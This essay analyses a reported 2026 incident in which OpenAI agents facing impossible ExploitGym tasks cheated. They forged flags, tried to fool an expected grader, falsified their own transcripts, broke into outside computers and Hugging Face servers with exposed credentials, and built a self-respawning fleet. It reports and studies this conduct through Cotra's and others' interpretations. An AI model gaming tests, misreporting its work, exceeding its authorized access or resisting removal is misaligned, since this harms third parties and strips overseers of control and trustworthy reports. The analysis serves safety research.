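The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent attacks a program through one specified flaw. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions prohibited getting the flag any other way. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, so many agents had a task they couldn't complete honestly.

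OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 8 July, some agents looking for ways to cheat found they could leave messages in a system that supplied software to all of them. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined this message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

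Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without attacking anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check the record of their actions and fail anyone who had got the flag the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the flag and passed. Instead, they spent the next few days trying to get round the check they expected, mainly by studying the grader and trying to replace the impossible programs with easier ones. They also tampered with the records of their own actions, and at least 96 of the transcripts contain false entries.

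The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' search for information about the grader. One agent noticed the site held a restricted set of another AI's attempts at a similar test, and asked the others whether anyone could access it. On 10 July another agent found working login details that somebody had left exposed online. Early the next morning it found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join. Many of them, including all the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

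Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board took part in the attack, partly because they had already spent hours looking for ways to cheat. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. But most of the others never found the message board, so the 3.5% figure doesn't measure restraint.

### What the agents hoped to gain

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, and less to steal answers. They had an AI system label the reasons that 100 of the agents that joined during the busiest hour gave in their written reasoning. One agent could have several reasons.

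| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
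| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same system labeled understanding the grader as the main reason for about 60 of the 100. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

Almost everything in the table is an instrumental goal, but only some of these goals are convergent. Information about ExploitGym's grader helps an agent cheat on ExploitGym but would be no use to an agent that wanted paperclips or coffee. Login details and infrastructure would help with nearly anything an agent does on a computer.

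The two kinds of reason mostly occurred together. Of the 100 agents, 97 wanted information about the grader, so at least 63 of the 66 interested in infrastructure or login details wanted it too. The table therefore gives little evidence that any agents gathered general resources without also having the test in mind.

### Cotra's interpretation

In a September 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra said that the agents had done many things for "broad, opportunistic, instrumental convergence-type reasons", without a specific idea of how each would help them cheat. This description is Cotra's, though people sometimes credit it to the investigators' report. The report's main conclusions concern the agents' efforts to fool the grader. Its closest statement to Cotra's is that agents wanted to increase the "generic capabilities" of the group.

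Her main example is internet access. The agents already had a clumsy way of reaching the internet, but on 9 July they broke into a computing environment that another organisation was renting, which gave them much freer access. They used the environment first for online research and only later as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. By 13 July they had also gained administrator access to the system that supplied their software, but Wijk and colleagues aren't sure whether they ever used that access.

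She also points to the agents' written reasoning, in which they often described something as a general capability that might help "the collective", their name for the group. The first agent to run its own programs on Hugging Face's servers had hoped to find earlier attempts at its task there. It reasoned that these might contain new ideas even if they had all failed, and that it had a large budget and could help others.

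Cotra contrasts this with how models cheated a year earlier. A model writing software might have spent a few minutes finding the tests for its code and editing them so that they passed. The agents in July worked on some of their projects for days, and she thinks they would have continued for weeks.

These examples show agents gathering widely useful things before they had a specific use for them. That supports claim (b), that capable agents will pursue widely useful means, and the evidence did not come from a test designed to look for such behaviour. It is weaker evidence of convergence, which is a claim about agents with *different* final goals. These agents had different programs to break into, but they were all trying to pass the same test and expected the same grader.

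One other case comes closer. According to Cotra, OpenAI has described an agent whose impossible biology task required a tool that was missing or broken. That agent also broke out of its isolated environment and cheated. So agents with very different tasks used the same means, although both may have had the same final goal of passing whatever test they were given.

### Reward hacking on a large scale

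A simpler explanation is reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. On this account, OpenAI gave very persistent agents a test that many of them couldn't pass honestly, and they cheated. In earlier laboratory tests, models took forbidden shortcuts more often when the official route was blocked.

Reward hacking explains why the agents studied the grader so closely and why they carried on after realizing they had gone too far. Many wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether the attack was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

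But the incident could involve both reward hacking and instrumental convergence. Calling it reward hacking identifies what the agents were trying to achieve, while instrumental convergence concerns the resources they would acquire to achieve it. An agent has a reason to want internet access whether its final goal is to get a passing mark or to cure a disease.

The two explanations differ more in what they imply about prevention. If the cause was an impossible test combined with training that had rewarded cheating, developers could remove much of the danger by fixing both. Cotra similarly recommends removing training tasks that reward hacking instead of adding penalties for it elsewhere. If agents also seek means that are useful for many goals, even for honest purposes, better tests won't be enough. An agent with a difficult but possible task might still try to use someone else's computers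 to complete it.

A few agents on the message board had tasks that they could solve. One solved its task properly and then used its genuine flag to confirm that the group's method of generating flags worked. Comparing how often agents with solvable and unsolvable tasks joined the attack would help to show how much joining depended on having no honest way to succeed.

### Habits from training

Some of what looks like planning may have been habit. In the interview, Cotra and Patel describe OpenAI's own report on the incident, which covers a longer period. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate through an approved tool. From May onwards, agents also set up unauthorized message boards during training, and Cotra understands from the report that training may have directly reinforced this. In some cases, training reinforced attempts to break out of their isolated environments. Patel compares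 an agent with such a habit to a smoker who keeps going out for a cigarette. The agent might look for the internet at every opportunity without a reason.

This fits the way many agents joined the attack. They often took up whatever work was under way without thinking much about whether it would help with their own task. Patel compares them to people who come across a riot and decide to flip a bus too.

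Habit doesn't explain the whole incident. Cotra points out that training can't have reinforced the complete plan, because the agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training. She thinks they combined habits with a general ability to plan, much as people combine instincts with long-term ambitions.

Some agents also gave up a course of action when it stopped looking worthwhile, which habit wouldn't readily explain. One had proposed a risky kind of experiment on the grader, which other agents then carried out. When its own turn came, it estimated that a new method of cheating had less than a 5% chance of being needed, while testing it carried perhaps a 20% risk of ruining its submission, so it decided against the test. Another agent, which coordinated hundreds of others, sent some into Hugging Face to find out whether the programs they had to attack were running there. They found no connection,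 and the coordinator seems to have lost interest, although its transcript ends soon afterwards.

The most likely explanation is therefore a mixture of planning and habit. Planning best explains why some agents started and directed the projects, and habits of persistence and cooperation probably explain much of the rush to join them.

Patel also asked why agents should care about a test score after training, when it could no longer affect them. Cotra answered that a developer would have no use for a model that tried hard only during training, and would discard it and train another. Developers therefore end up with models that keep trying in tests and in ordinary use. Cotra's argument makes the incident more relevant to deployed systems, but it doesn't show whether the agents valued a high score for its own sake or were doing what the prompt asked with too much determination.

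### The resemblance to Minsky's machine

Like the machine in Minsky's story, the agents had a narrow task, met an obstacle and took other people's resources to overcome it, though nobody had given them the goal of attacking a company.

But unlike Minsky's machine, which needs a real proof, the agents settled for looking as if they had succeeded. In this they were closer to Omohundro's chess robot when it raises its win counter instead of winning games. They also broke into a company's servers to learn how to fool a check that didn't exist. The attack did real harm and was of no use to them, which shows that an agent can be dangerous even when it misjudges what will help it reach its goal.

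The agents also valued things other than their task. One got access to an email account and asked the group whether it could write politely to a researcher for permission to use some data. Another agent vetoed the idea as "social engineering", the manipulation of people to get into a system, and the first agent obeyed. This restraint was strange during a hacking campaign, but it could only make their task harder.

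### What did not appear

Wijk and colleagues do not describe the agents as having a final goal such as taking control of OpenAI or harming people. The agents' projects were about passing the test or helping other agents pass it. The agents seldom thought about people. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what was happening, but none did. The agents also rarely tried to deceive people, and when they did, it was mostly by giving harmful code a bland description.

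Cotra considers this lack of interest in people one of the most reassuring features of the incident, but doubts that it would last. The agents took their ideas from a paper that described an automated grader. She thinks that if the paper had described human reviewers, the agents would probably have put the same effort into fooling them. Her inference is reasonable given how closely the agents followed the paper, but nobody has tested it.

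Some agents were surprisingly willing to give up self-preservation, the instrumental goal that Russell's coffee robot illustrates. They volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, or end their run altogether, to get information for others. One volunteer was told to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath". Most of these volunteers had little to lose. Many were close to the end of their budget, or thought the grader would fail them anyway because they had already seen the flag. One agent still had a very large budget but agreed to the sacrifice after reasoning that its utility might be "already near zero".

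Having little to lose explains why an agent would accept the risk, but not why it would help. An agent whose only final goal was its own passing mark would gain nothing from information that arrived after its run had ended. Perhaps these agents also valued the success of others, or carried over a habit of cooperation from training. If they cared about the group's success, it made sense to give up one run to improve the chances of hundreds. That would also fit Bostrom's point that a program needn't preserve itself if others with the same goal can carry on.

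The agents protected their access to other people's computers. Patel quotes Hugging Face's technical report as saying that the agents built a "self-respawning fleet" on 11 machines, which would have survived simple attempts to delete it. Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters. The agents' behavior looks like instrumental self-protection, though they were protecting their access to someone else's system rather than their own existence.

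Cotra expects more capable agents to go further. OpenAI had launched each of the agents in July with a set budget, and as far as the investigators know, the agents had no way to launch others themselves. Cotra thinks that if they had been able to, they would probably have set up a group of unmonitored agents to help them cheat. Omohundro similarly predicted that his chess robot would copy itself onto other machines.

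OpenAI's report makes this less speculative. Between 13 and 19 July, after the period that the outside investigators studied, agents gained full administrative access to one of the company's own research clusters. According to Cotra, their activity was so conspicuous that OpenAI's security staff soon shut them down. Agents with such access might be able to launch other agents, but she doesn't know what this cluster would have allowed them to do. The incident therefore gives only limited support to claim (c), that the result will be disastrous. The agents did serious damage to one company and gained control of part of another, but people were still able to stop them.

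### How far to trust the evidence

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The roughly 285 transcripts they had during the second visit turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI provided more, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts and the coverage to over 90%. METR took no payment for the work, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI.

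Wijk and colleagues could read only a small part of this material themselves, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to do most of the reading. It made mistakes that they sometimes didn't notice for a while, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They found no sign that it lied to them, but they say they might not have noticed if it had.

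The evidence for the agents' motives is weaker than the evidence for the sequence of events. The investigators could trace a message to the agent that sent it, but they relied on an AI system to interpret why the agent sent it. An agent's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of what caused its behaviour. OpenAI let the investigators quote only thirty passages of this reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. One noted omission concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model behind most of the attack.

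The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Researchers could learn more by running the same model again with tasks it could solve, or with a different kind of impossible task. But OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Cotra thinks this was a mistake, because studying the model under tighter security would have been a valuable way to learn what went wrong.
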